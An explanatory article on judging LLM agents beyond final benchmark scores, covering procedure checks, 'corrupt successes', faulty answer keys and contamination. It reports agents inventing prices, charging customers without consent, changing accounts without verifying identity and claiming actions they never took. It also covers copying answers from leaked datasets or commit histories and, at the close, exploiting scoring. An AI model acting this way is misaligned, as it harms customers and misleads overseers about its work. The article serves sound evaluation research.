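# Reliability of LLM agents beyond the final score: controlled steps, evidence for decisions, and the causes of failure

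## What does an agent's score measure, and what does it leave out?

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) that works on a task by taking actions, such as searching a database or editing a file, and using each result to choose the next action. Developers compare agents using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, each with a method for scoring an attempt. Most of these methods use only the final answer or the final state of the records that the agent could change. Such an endpoint score doesn't show whether the agent followed the rules along the way, whether it had grounds for its actions or, if it failed, where it went wrong.

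### How an agent works

A language model on its own only produces text. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic LLM as an LLM plus a harness. The harness is ordinary software around the model. It sends the model a block of text with instructions, the conversation so far and a list of tools, each with a name and the arguments it takes. The model replies with a message or a tool call, such as a request to look up an order. The harness carries out the call, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. This loop continues until the model finishes or the harness reaches a limit. *Evaluating LLM-based Agents for Multi-Turn Conversations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that an early mistake can affect much later turns, because the output of each turn feeds the next.

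A step is one turn of the loop and its result. A run is one complete attempt at a task, and a trace is the recorded sequence of its steps. The same agent may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next because the model's output is partly random, so some benchmarks also report pass^k, the chance that all k runs succeed. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the harness together, so a score never measures the model alone.

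An agent sees only part of the world it acts on. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for customer-service agents, describes this formally. The state comprises the databases and the interaction history, and an action is a tool call or a message. A transition function takes the current state and an action, and returns a new state and an observation. The agent receives only the observation. It can therefore be right about the state without having observed it, and an endpoint score does not show whether it had.

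### Three ways to compute an endpoint score

τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, compares databases. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built a simulated shop and a simulated airline. A second language model plays the customer, while the agent has a written policy and tools for reading and changing the records. The researchers wrote each customer's instructions so that only one final database is possible under the policy. In one task a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items and, if she can do only one of these, asks what each would save her. The run passes if the return of the bottle, to the right card, is the only change to the database, and if the strings "54.04" and "41.64" appear in the agent's replies. The reward is the product of these two checks, each worth 0 or 1. Yao and colleagues themselves call a reward of 1 possibly "necessary but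 not sufficient", because the agent might have issued the return without the confirmation that the policy demands.

In τ²-bench, a later version, a task can also require particular tool calls or check whether a plain-language statement about the conversation is true, so the score does not always measure only the endpoint. But each task uses only some of these checks, and the telecom tasks use only conditions on the final state. *SpeechGym* (2026), which reuses the τ²-bench evaluator to train voice agents, describes its reward as checking database rows, tool arguments and required strings, "never how the interaction was conducted". In March 2026 Sierra, the company behind the series, released τ³-bench, with tests of voice conversation and of search through company documents. Sierra also corrected some of the older tasks.

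For software, the endpoint is a set of tests. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collects 2,294 problems from 12 Python projects, each pairing a real bug report or feature request with the change that the project's maintainers accepted. The agent receives the report and the code, and must produce a patch, a file listing the lines to change. A program applies the patch and runs the tests. At least one test failed before the maintainers' change and passed after it, and a median of 51 others check that existing features still work. The problem counts as resolved if all the tests pass, regardless of how closely the patch resembles the maintainers' change. The best model of 2023 resolved 1.96% of the problems. Anthropic has since reported that frontier models score above 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a later subset.

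*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) tests general-purpose assistants on 466 questions, each with a single correct short answer. One asks for the enrolment in a clinical trial on acne patients, as listed on the US National Institutes of Health website, and the answer is 90. A program tidies the format of the agent's answer and compares it with the stored one. GPT-4 with plugins scored 15% in 2023, compared with 92% for people. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) later recorded 64.8% for Claude Opus 4 on the public questions.

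Mialon and colleagues argue that getting a precise answer right is some evidence of sound reasoning, whereas faulty reasoning can easily lead to the right option in a multiple-choice test. This argument is reasonable for a question whose answer is "White; 5876", an astronaut's name and his minutes in space. It is much weaker when the agent must decide whether to pay a refund, because there are only two options and a careless agent will often pick the right one.

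### Constraints, evidence and causes

A score based only on the final state leaves out three properties of a run. One is whether each step stays within its constraints, which cover the tools the agent may use, their order, and what it must tell the customer or ask her first. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 120 customer-service tasks in six regulated fields, gives an example from banking. Two agents file the same dispute over an unauthorised payment and leave identical records. Under a US rule, Regulation E, a bank that requires written confirmation of a spoken complaint must say so at the time and give the address. Only one agent does this, so the other's customer may never learn that she has to confirm her complaint in writing.

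A decision or claim has evidence grounding if it is supported by something the agent observed before making it. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) applies a version of this to what agents tell customers, requiring that at every step t, the data in the agent's messages be a subset of the tool results received up to t. The time limit is needed because a lookup made after a refund cannot have justified the refund. The same test can be extended to decisions, because a decision to pay also presupposes facts. *READY or Not* (2026), which is about qualifying agents for use in companies, adds that the evidence must be observable, such as a retrieved source, a tool call or a change of state. Reasoning that the model never recorded does not count, because nobody can inspect it.

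The remaining property is that a failure can be traced to a cause, meaning a particular step and the agent or component that took it. Researchers disagree about what makes a step the cause. Guan and colleagues surveyed nearly 250 sources and found that existing frameworks measure task completion well but generally don't analyze failures in detail.

These properties matter to different people for different reasons. A customer needs the notice, or the chance to refuse, before the agent moves her money. She also acts on what the agent tells her, so an invented delivery date harms her even when the database is right. If the run fails, she wants the problem fixed and may not care which step caused it.

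Developers do care how an agent reached its result. When a task fails, the trace may show that the agent made a genuine mistake or that the scoring program rejected a valid solution. These problems need different repairs, which is why Anthropic tells developers to read traces. Developers can also identify runs that passed by luck by looking for broken constraints and groundless decisions.

An auditor who comes in later must use the record alone to establish whether the required notice came before the filing, whether the facts behind a payment were known at the time, and whose error it was if the payment was wrong. Yu and colleagues write their requirements for this reader. Each of their "rule cards" links a legal provision to the evidence in the trace that would show compliance. They caution that a failed check points to a possible violation and is not a legal finding.

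### One refund, three runs

In an invented example, a customer has two orders, a kettle for $40 and a lamp for $90. She has returned the kettle and asks for a refund. The shop's policy requires the agent to check the warehouse record for the parcel's arrival before paying any refund. The kettle has arrived. A second agent reviews each refund before payment but sees only the draft.

| Step | Run A | Run B | Run C |
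|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists the customer's orders | Lists the customer's orders | Lists the customer's orders |
| 2 | Opens the kettle order | Opens the kettle order | Opens the lamp order |
| 3 | Reads the refund policy | Reads the refund policy | Reads the refund policy |
| 4 | Checks the warehouse record: parcel arrived | Skips the check; tells the customer that her return has arrived | Skips the check; tells the customer that her return has arrived |
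| 5 | Drafts a $40 refund | Drafts a $40 refund | Drafts a $90 refund |
| 6 | Reviewing agent approves | Reviewing agent approves | Reviewing agent approves |
| 7 | Refunds the kettle and confirms | Refunds the kettle and confirms | Refunds the lamp and confirms |

Comparing the final databases gives Runs A and B a score of 1 and Run C a score of 0. But Run B broke the policy, and its message at step 4 was true only by luck. If the parcel had still been in the post, the same seven steps would have paid for goods that the shop did not have. Run B is a corrupt success, which is a run that the benchmark passes even though the agent broke a required procedure or misreported what it did or saw. Cao and colleagues classed 27 to 78% of the successes in their tests as corrupt.

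Run C ends with the agent confirming a refund that went to the wrong order. This is a false success, a failed run that the agent reports as successful. The endpoint score records the failure but does not show what to repair. The agent opened the wrong order at step 2, and the check it skipped at step 4 would have exposed the mistake because no lamp had been returned. The reviewing agent could also have stopped the payment at step 6, but the mistake was hard to spot because the draft looked normal.

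*EAIR* (2026), a study of company systems built from several agents, found that 62.1% of episodes in one workflow bypassed the only reviewer that had the policy. A score for the final decision does not reflect these bypasses.

Judging outcome and process separately gives four cells:

| | Process sound | Process unsound |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome right | Run A | Run B |
| Outcome wrong | (none of the three) | Run C |

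Yu and colleagues score CXBench this way and count a run as a success only if it passes on both. An endpoint score merges the two cells in each row. A run would belong in the empty cell if a warehouse worker had scanned the wrong parcel and the agent checked, read "arrived" and paid for something that never came. The mistake would be the worker's, so changing the agent would be the wrong response.

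Which column a run falls in depends on which rules the evaluator counts. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) checks traces against the agent's instructions and records a violation when an agent writes to the user and calls a tool in the same message. That may affect how the software runs, but it is much less serious than paying before the parcel arrives. A process score is therefore hard to interpret without the list of rules it is based on.

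### Who grades the steps

Ordinary code can check part of the process column. It can search the trace for a warehouse lookup on the right order and confirm that the lookup came before the refund. It is much worse at deciding whether a sentence would mislead a customer. For such questions, evaluators use an LLM judge, a language model that receives all or part of a trace with instructions on what to look for and returns a verdict. Cao and colleagues used GPT-5 as the judge in their tests. It received the policy, the expected result and the full transcript, and identified the turn at which each violation occurred.

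Yu and colleagues split the checks between code and an LLM judge. The code checks the order of events, the permissions for each tool, and whether what the customer confirmed matches what went into the system. The LLM judge uses a checklist to assess wording, such as whether the agent made misleading promises. The process fails if any item in either set of checks fails.

A judge is also a model and can be wrong. Mialon and colleagues avoided judges in 2023, partly because a judge then had to be stronger than the model under test, and partly because judges had subtle biases, such as preferring the first option. Anthropic recommends grading with code where possible. When a judge is needed, it advises developers to compare the judge's verdicts with those of human experts and to let the judge answer "Unknown".

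### The case for scoring only the end

Endpoint scores are common for good reasons. Comparing two databases takes almost no effort and leaves little to argue about. Yao and colleagues chose this method because it replaces subjective and noisy human judgments. They put their effort into the tasks instead, running each retail task more than 40 times to find instructions that allowed more than one result.

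Agents can also earn the same endpoint score by different routes. Anthropic found that tests for an exact sequence of tool calls break too easily, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers had not expected. It advises that it is often better to "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took". Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, on coding agents, likewise warns against enforcing a rigid sequence on complex tasks, but still recommends having a judge assess whether the agent's steps solved the problem safely.

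This is a strong argument against prescribing every step an agent takes, but a weak one against checking constraints. A constraint such as "check the warehouse before paying" fixes the order of two steps and leaves the rest free. Anthropic's own sample evaluation for a refund agent includes such checks. Besides testing that the refund went through, it requires a call that verifies the customer's identity, and it has a judge confirm that the reply is based on the policy the agent looked up.

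An endpoint score lets an agent choose its own steps but checks for an outcome fixed in advance, so it doesn't always reward an unexpected solution. On a τ²-bench task about booking a flight, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy and failed the task as written, although Anthropic considers the result better for the user.

How much a score based on the end result leaves out depends on the task. Most of the value of a bug fix lies in the code, and the order in which the agent opened files rarely matters. The warehouse check exists because nobody knows at the moment of payment whether the outcome is right. Scoring whether an agent followed such rules takes more work than comparing databases, since somebody first has to write the rules down. For CXBench, Yu and colleagues extracted 55 obligations from regulatory texts, merged them into 53 rule cards and had three senior software engineers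 review each one.

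## How often does a passing run break the rules along the way?

τ-bench already gives the agent a written policy, so an evaluator can check runs against that text without drafting new rules. Cao and colleagues did so with a method they call Procedure-Aware Evaluation. Between 27 and 78% of the passing runs, depending on the model and the domain, failed at least one of their checks. The failures vary widely in seriousness. One agent took $209 from a customer who had agreed to pay $69, while another described a rule about flight changes and left out an exception.

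### Six checks and a gate

Cao and colleagues divide an agent's actions into reads, which retrieve information such as the details of an order; writes, which change a record; and communications, which are messages to the customer. An agent can make a mistake in one kind of action and not in the others. For example, it might make a forbidden refund but give the customer only true information, or invent a price without changing the database.

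Four "integrity" checks compare these actions with the policy, the tool results or each other. Two more measure how well the agent served the customer. Each check gives a run 1 if every step passes and 0 otherwise. The table applies all six to Run B, the hypothetical refund in which the agent paid the right amount for the right order but skipped the warehouse check.

| Check | What it requires | Run B |
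|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | Every action obeys the policy | 0: paid without checking the warehouse |
| Policy faithfulness | Whatever the agent says about the policy is in the policy | 1 |
| Execution consistency | The actions that the agent reports match the actions it took | 1 |
| Data faithfulness | The data in its messages come from tool results it has already received | 0: no result showed that the parcel had arrived |
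| Intent adherence | The agent respects the customer's stated wishes | 1 |
| Question fulfilment | The agent answers direct questions or explains why it can't | 1 |

If the agent had also told the customer that it had checked the warehouse record, Run B would fail on execution consistency too, because the trace contains no call to look up that record.

The gated score multiplies the benchmark's own result by the six checks:

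gated score = task success × policy compliance × policy faithfulness × execution consistency × data faithfulness × intent adherence × question fulfilment

For Run B, the product is 1 × 0 × 1 × 1 × 0 × 1 × 1 = 0, and either zero alone would have made it 0. Run A ends with the same database and keeps its score of 1.

### What happened to three models' scores

Cao and colleagues tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks. Each model attempted each task four times, with GPT-4.1 playing the customer. The researchers then had GPT-5 judge the transcripts on all six checks.

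| Model and domain | Success | Gated success | pass^4 | Gated pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Kimi, retail | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Mistral, retail | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5, airline | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Kimi, airline | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Mistral, airline | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.02 |

When runs that broke the rules no longer count as successes, GPT-5 loses about 27% of its successes in each domain, while Mistral loses 76% in retail and 78% in airline. In retail, Mistral scores higher than Kimi on ordinary success rate but lower on the gated score, so a company choosing between them by success rate would pick the model that breaks the rules more often.

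Pass^4 drops more steeply partly because a task no longer counts if even one of its four runs fails a check. GPT-5's pass@4 in retail, the chance that at least one of four runs succeeds, fell only from 0.92 to 0.87. So GPT-5 produced at least one clean run for nearly every retail task it could solve, which means it was able to follow the policy but did so inconsistently.

The researchers read all 131 corrupt successes from the airline domain and sorted the violations by check. GPT-5's violations were the most varied. It offered compensation that the policy did not allow, misstated cancellation rules, and sometimes agreed to an action without making the tool call. In one run, a customer insisted that she was a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up her profile, which listed her as "regular", but still transferred her to a human colleague with a note calling her a Gold member. The run passed because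 the task required only a profile lookup and an unchanged database.

For Kimi, 78% of the violations concerned policy. It told one customer about a nonexistent 48-hour free cancellation window. In two other runs, it offered to put a refund on a travel certificate, then switched to a gift card without asking when the booking system rejected the certificate. It also told one of those two customers that his 11 pm flight left at 5 pm.

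Mistral often made up data. The customer who paid $209 had asked for a cabin upgrade, and Mistral quoted him $69 without looking up the price. It then charged the $209 to his gift card without asking him again. Another customer wanted business class for three people, and Mistral quoted him the price for one passenger, $1,197, as the total.

These profiles rest on small numbers. GPT-5's leading category, policy compliance, has 13 violations and the next has 11. Mistral's top three have 27, 25 and 23. Only Kimi has a clear leading category, with false or unsupported statements about policy making up 22 of its 46 violations. Some failures to act weren't the agent's fault. In four Mistral runs and at least two GPT-5 runs, the simulated customer ended the conversation before the agent had a turn to make the call.

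### Rules taken from the agent's own instructions

AgentPex, the tool presented in *Willful Disobedience*, uses a language model to list the agent's rules before judging anything. The model reads the agent's standing instructions and tool descriptions and extracts only the rules that the text states outright. It sorts them into rules about what the agent may say, rules about the order of steps, forbidden sequences of tool calls, and limits on the arguments of each call. The airline instructions yielded 68 rules about what the agent may say and 36 about the order of steps. The model also predicts a plan and a final state from the customer's request.

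LLM judges then score the trace from 0 to 100 in each category. The overall score is a weighted average, but it cannot exceed the lowest score in the most important categories. A small slip therefore lowers the overall score, whereas Cao and colleagues' gate would reduce it to zero. AgentPex doesn't need an answer key, and judging a trace costs about two cents.

The researchers applied AgentPex to 424 traces from τ²-bench. Of the 58 traces in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, got a perfect benchmark score, 48 (83%) contained at least one violation. In one, a customer asked for help with flights booked for the same day, and the agent cancelled the correct two. AgentPex marked the trace down to 85 because the agent wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message, remarked that her itinerary "now makes more sense", and did not reopen the bookings to confirm the cancellations.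 That last requirement came from the predicted plan.

The 83% figure is weak evidence of harm. Writing a message and calling a tool at the same time accounted for 449 of the 723 violations in Claude's traces, including those of failed runs. The paper's counts can be read to mean that this happened in 128 of the model's 140 traces. If so, at most 12 of the 58 perfect-score traces avoided it, and this formal rule alone would be enough to flag at least 46 of the 48 that had violations. A single mistake can also count twice if the extraction model lists the same instruction under two headings.

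The results for o4-mini show why a count of violations can mislead. It never mixed text with a tool call, and it scored 80.6 for following rules about the order of steps, compared with 59.2 for Claude. But it was the only one of the three models that changed customers' accounts without first verifying who they were. It did this seven times, and most shops would consider that worse than hundreds of badly formatted messages.

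### Do the violations matter?

Endpoint scores already catch many of the worst actions. *NOMOS* (2026), a study of software that blocks forbidden tool calls, points out that an ineligible cancellation in τ²-bench leaves the database in the wrong state, so the run fails. Passing runs should therefore contain relatively few forbidden writes, and more of their violations should be false statements, skipped checks and missing consents. One exception is a passing run by Mistral that cancelled a booking for a reason the policy does not accept.

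But false statements can do real damage. The customer with the 11 pm flight might spend six hours waiting at the airport. In five of the eight runs that Cao and colleagues describe at length, the correct outcome was an unchanged database, which an agent can also produce by failing to do what it promised. Mistral told the customer in the party of three that their upgrade would cost $474 extra. He agreed, but the upgrade was never made, and he would have found out at check-in. Cao and colleagues picked some of these runs for their severity, so the runs aren't typical, but a database comparison would miss this kind of harm however often it occurred.

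The other worry is that a binary gate overcounts, because its result depends on how many things the evaluator checks. If six independent checks each found a fault in 5% of runs, the gate would reject 26%, which is close to GPT-5's rate. Across all of GPT-5's retail runs, successful or not, 17% contained a false statement about policy and 9% failed the policy compliance check. An evaluator who checked only policy compliance would find a much lower rate of corrupt success. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their gate treats every violation as equally serious, and suggest weighting violations by risk.

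Some later benchmarks use a narrower definition. *AutoOntologyBench* (2026) counts a successful run as valid if no forbidden action changed the system's state. It logs attempts that the system rejected, but they do not affect the score. Run B would still fail under this definition because the refund went through without the required check, but the unsupported message about the parcel would no longer count against it.

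*CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of tasks in company software, uses fixed checks for forbidden actions, forbidden arguments and changes to protected records. In 2,640 attempts at tasks with such checks, the agents passed all of them 91.2% of the time. Most failures on these tasks came from required work the agent had not done properly.

This result differs from Cao and colleagues' because the two studies count different things. The 8.8% of attempts that broke a rule in *CRM-Agent-Bench* include failed ones, and the fixed checks don't cover false statements to customers. The closest figure for GPT-5 in retail is almost the same, with 9% of runs failing on policy compliance. Most of the difference between 9% and 27% comes from counting what the agent said as well as what it did. An agent that talks to customers should be judged on what it tells them, but checking actions alone is probably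 enough for one that only updates records.

### What the judge may have missed

GPT-5's verdicts also contain errors. Cao and colleagues checked a random sample of 150 verdicts by hand and confirmed 134 (89.3%). They confirmed between 93.8% and 95.2% of the 131 airline cases, depending on the model. Removing the false alarms would lower the rate of corrupt success on airline tasks only from about 27% to 25% for GPT-5 and from 78% to 74% for Mistral.

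Both checks measure precision, the share of reported violations that are real, but not recall, the share of real violations that the judge reports. Measuring recall would require someone to look for violations in runs that the judge had cleared. The true rates could therefore be higher than the published ones by an unknown amount. GPT-5 also judged its own runs. If it overlooks the kinds of mistakes it tends to make, some of its lead over Kimi and Mistral is an artefact of the judging.

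*Willful Disobedience* has a similar gap. The researchers checked 15 of the judge's verdicts on what the agent had said, and all 13 reported violations were real. The judge had found no violation in the other two, which are far too few to estimate how many violations it misses.

Cao and colleagues also found faulty tasks in the test set. Some had answer keys that ruled out a legitimate solution, and some runs passed only because the conversation stopped early. In one such run, GPT-5 correctly refused to cancel a ticket and offered the customer a new booking, as the policy allowed. The run passed because the customer's next message ended the conversation, but it would have failed if GPT-5 had made the booking. The researchers say there were few such cases, so removing them probably wouldn't change the rates much, but the paper doesn't report the rates without them.

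All three models date from 2025. Newer models may well follow policies more closely, and repeating the test with the same six checks would show whether they do. The better evidence on 2026 models is about code.

### Code that passes its tests

A patch can pass every test and still be wrong. This differs from Run B, where the agent reached the right outcome through a flawed process. Checking whether the agent followed its instructions won't necessarily reveal a wrong patch, but better tests or a careful reader might.

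METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three Python projects to review 296 patches written by AI agents for SWE-bench Verified. METR did not tell them where the patches came from. The maintainers decided whether to accept (merge) each patch into the project and gave a reason if they refused. They also reviewed 47 patches written by people that the projects had already merged. They accepted only about 68% of these, so METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68 to allow for disagreement among reviewers.

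Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agents' patches that passed the tests. On average, the share of problems with an acceptable patch was 24.2 percentage points lower than the share with a passing patch. Some patches did not fix the bug or broke other code, while others worked but did not meet the project's style standards.

Half is therefore too high an estimate of the share of passing patches that are wrong. It may also be too high for the share that are useless, because the agents had only one attempt and, unlike human contributors, could not respond to comments. METR does not claim that the agents cannot write acceptable patches. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

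*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found incorrect patches that passed all the developers' tests, and traced some of them to vague problem descriptions. The review *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes another 2025 study that added tests to SWE-bench and found 345 patches wrongly labelled as passing.

*SWE-ABS* (2026) also strengthened the tests and examined 100 patches that passed the old tests but failed the new ones. Of these, 47 had logic errors and 35 fixed the main case but overlooked others. By a cautious estimate, the new tests also rejected valid solutions in 53 of 500 cases.

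Adding tests solves only part of the problem. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) studied SWE-Gym, a set of tasks for training agents, and found 484 incorrect patches that passed. The researchers' new tests rejected 264 of them. They added no tests to 81 of the affected tasks, mostly because every passing patch except the reference solution was wrong, so they had no second correct patch to confirm that a new test would accept more than one valid solution.

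Passing the tests is also weak evidence that the agent understood the code. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) checked the claims that coding agents made as they worked. For every model, the share of false claims was only 0.9 to 2.1 percentage points higher in runs that failed the tests than in runs that passed. Many false claims are harmless, because the agent corrects itself or the patch does not depend on them. But some lead to defects that the tests don't cover.

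The problem persists in newer models. *PatchBench* (2026) asks agents to repair security flaws that make a program crash. An agent can sometimes stop the crash by changing what the program does, so the benchmark also tests whether the program still behaves as expected on harmless inputs. Some patches leave the program in the wrong state but pass every check except the comparison of its output state. Counting these patches as successes would raise the agents' scores by 4.7 to 11.3 percentage points, with an increase of 9.4 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from 2026.

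*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. Its 150 tasks were written by the maintainers of the projects concerned, who divided their requirements into blockers, which would stop them from merging a patch, and lesser matters such as readability. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other patch receives a weighted score for the requirements it meets. This avoids one fault of Cao and colleagues' gate, under which a minor lapse loses the whole score. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model when the benchmark was released in June 2026, scored 34.3% on the hardest 100 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50.

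These are Cognition's own results. Epoch AI's independent page on a later version, *FrontierCode 1.1*, is labeled "Not enough info". The scores also depend on what each maintainer chose to make a blocker. In one task, the agent had to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the program behaves the same either way, but the maintainer had made this a blocker because the warning could break if somebody later changed where the function sends its output.

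## When does the benchmark itself give the wrong score?

A benchmark can also fail an agent that did everything right. In one of τ-bench's airline tasks, a customer complains about a delayed flight but doesn't want to change or cancel the booking. The policy allows compensation for a delay only after a change or cancellation, yet the answer key required a $150 certificate, so an agent could pass only by breaking the policy.

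A benchmark can give the wrong score even when its answer key is correct. An agent may look up an answer it was supposed to work out, or exploit a bug in the scoring program. A change in the harness can also raise or lower the same model's score.

### Wrong answer keys

Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, reported the mistake about the certificate after reviewing all 50 airline and 115 retail tasks by hand. They list corrections to the keys of 24 airline tasks. One key required the agent to charge a customer for two bags that should have been free, and another required it to book tickets for the wrong people. Others accepted only one of several solutions that the policy allows. They also found 31 airline and 53 retail instructions too vague. For example, a customer might ask to pay with "the credit card" when two are on file and the key accepts only one.

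The corrected version, τ-Bench Verified, has new keys and more detailed instructions for the simulated customer. Cuadron and colleagues ran three models on both versions and averaged the scores over three runs.

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
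| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

GPT-5 has the lowest airline score on the original tasks and the highest on the corrected ones, so the faults changed the ranking as well as the scores. The new answer keys may not explain the whole increase, because clearer instructions also make the tasks easier. At least one of the 24 corrections probably had no effect on scores, because it removes two flight searches and a calculation from the reference solution, none of which modifies the database.

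Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, audited the same 50 airline tasks before they knew of the earlier list. They found 25 faulty tasks, 20 of which were also on that list. The answer key conflicted with the policy in nine tasks, the customer's instructions were ambiguous in eight, and the database or the grading had an error in the other eight. The two teams disagreed about nine tasks, so whether a task is faulty is partly a matter of judgement.

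Removing the 25 tasks raised the average pass^5 of 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies that pass^5 on the removed tasks was only about 1.6%. Wrong keys would produce such a low figure, but so would the way Kirgis and colleagues searched for them. They began with tasks that almost every agent failed, and they told their LLM judges to consider only failed runs. This is a good way to find keys that reject correct runs, but it can't find keys that accept wrong ones, so the corrected figure of 40.0% may be too high.

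Answer keys can also be too lenient. *Veritas* (2026), a study of how to build better scoring programs, counted 24 airline tasks in τ²-bench whose reference solution leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that gives up can reach the same result. Researchers who measure agent reliability now use 26 of the original τ-bench airline tasks, leaving out those with known faults. This subset is described in *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

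### Tests that reject working code

Software benchmarks have the same problem, because a test can require details missing from the bug report. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. According to a summary by the website Useful Machines, OpenAI chose problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the audited problems. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro.

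That percentage applies only to the sample of hard problems, so it amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. The 362 problems outside the sample are probably less likely to have tests that reject correct solutions, since o3 solved them reliably. But some of them may be easy to pass because their tests are too weak, and a sample of hard problems won't reveal many weak tests.

OpenAI also objected that SWE-bench Verified is increasingly contaminated, meaning that models may have seen the problems and their solutions in training. Contamination makes the scores from narrow tests more misleading. If a test accepts only the maintainers' function name, a model that remembers their patch will pass, while a model that works from the bug report and writes an equally good patch with a different function name will fail.

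SWE-bench Pro, the replacement for SWE-bench Verified, has similar faults. Later in 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that many of the tasks, which come from real software projects, are too strict, too vague or misleading, and that OpenAI has withdrawn its endorsement. The 30% estimate covers the whole benchmark, so it is comparable to the 16% for SWE-bench Verified, not to the 59.4% for that benchmark's audited problems. The 16% is a minimum, because it assumes that the 362 unaudited problems have no faults. Even so, the audits give no reason to think that SWE-bench Pro is better.

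### Answers that the agent found

Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro. The Decoder reports that the company found some models copying fixes from the projects' commit histories, which record every change to the code. Kirgis and colleagues describe a similar problem in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that runs agents on several benchmarks. Some web agents found the benchmark's dataset online and copied the answers.

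A trace can show that an agent saw the answer, but the agent might have got the question right anyway. To measure how much success depends on a found answer, Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, built a test called AcquaBench. It uses questions from HotpotQA, a dataset in which each answer requires facts from more than one Wikipedia passage. The agent searches a store of passages, and the researchers ran every question under three conditions:

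- CLEAN: the store contains only the passages that the benchmark allows.
- GOLD: the researchers add a short sentence that states the correct answer to one of the passages.
- SHAM: they add the same sentence to the same passage, but with a wrong answer of the same type and about the same length.

One question was who wrote the screenplay for Alain Resnais's second film. In the CLEAN condition, the agent named three people and was wrong. In GOLD, it found the added sentence and correctly answered Alain Robbe-Grillet. In SHAM, it repeated the wrong name the researchers had planted.

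Luo and Peng used 135 questions and presented the search results in four ways: as documents, tool results, memory entries or messages from another agent. This gave 540 runs per model in each condition.

| Model | CLEAN | GOLD | SHAM | GOLD minus CLEAN | GOLD minus SHAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.0% | 70.9% | 45.0% | 18.0 points | 25.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.0% | 83.9% | 60.0% | 16.9 points | 23.9 points |
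| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0% | 83.3% | 64.3% | 11.3 points | 19.1 points |

GOLD and SHAM both add a sentence containing an answer, which is right in GOLD and wrong in SHAM. Agents scored 19.1 to 25.9 points higher on GOLD, so their success depended heavily on whether the planted answer was right. Comparing GOLD only with CLEAN, which has no added sentence, wouldn't be enough to prove that the agents used the answer. Any added sentence might change an agent's behaviour, for example by making one passage come up more often in searches. Subtracting the SHAM score from the GOLD score cancels out this effect.

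But the gap is not a measure of how much a leaked answer inflates a score. It has two parts:

GOLD − SHAM = (GOLD − CLEAN) + (CLEAN − SHAM)

The second part of each model's gap, seven or eight points, is the drop when a wrong answer is planted. An ordinary benchmark contains no planted wrong answers, so the better estimate of inflation is GOLD minus CLEAN, which is 11.3 to 18.0 points.

Leaked answers can also hide a real difference between models. Qwen2.5-32B beat the smaller Qwen2.5-14B by 5.0 points in the CLEAN condition but trailed it by 0.6 points in GOLD, a difference well within the margin of error.

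Luo and Peng built a detector that looks for these runs by searching each trace for a source that contains both the words of the question and the agent's answer. It worked well when a single passage gave the answer away. With Llama, it had a 93% chance of scoring a run that used the planted answer higher than an honest success. The researchers then split the answer between two passages. One contained a film's dedication to a code word, and the other identified the person the code word stood for. The agents still benefited, with GOLD 11.8 points above SHAM for Llama and 14.6 points above for Qwen2.5-32B. But the detector's chance of ranking the two kinds of run correctly fell to 38% for Llama and 14% for Qwen, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

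The experiment does not show how often agents find answers in practice, because the researchers planted every one. The split-answer test used only 36 questions, and all three models date from 2024. A newer model might be better both at noticing a planted falsehood and at piecing together a leaked answer.

### Runs that exploit the scoring

An agent can also get a task marked as solved by attacking the test itself. METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, that the score can depend more on how the evaluator counts these runs than on anything else.

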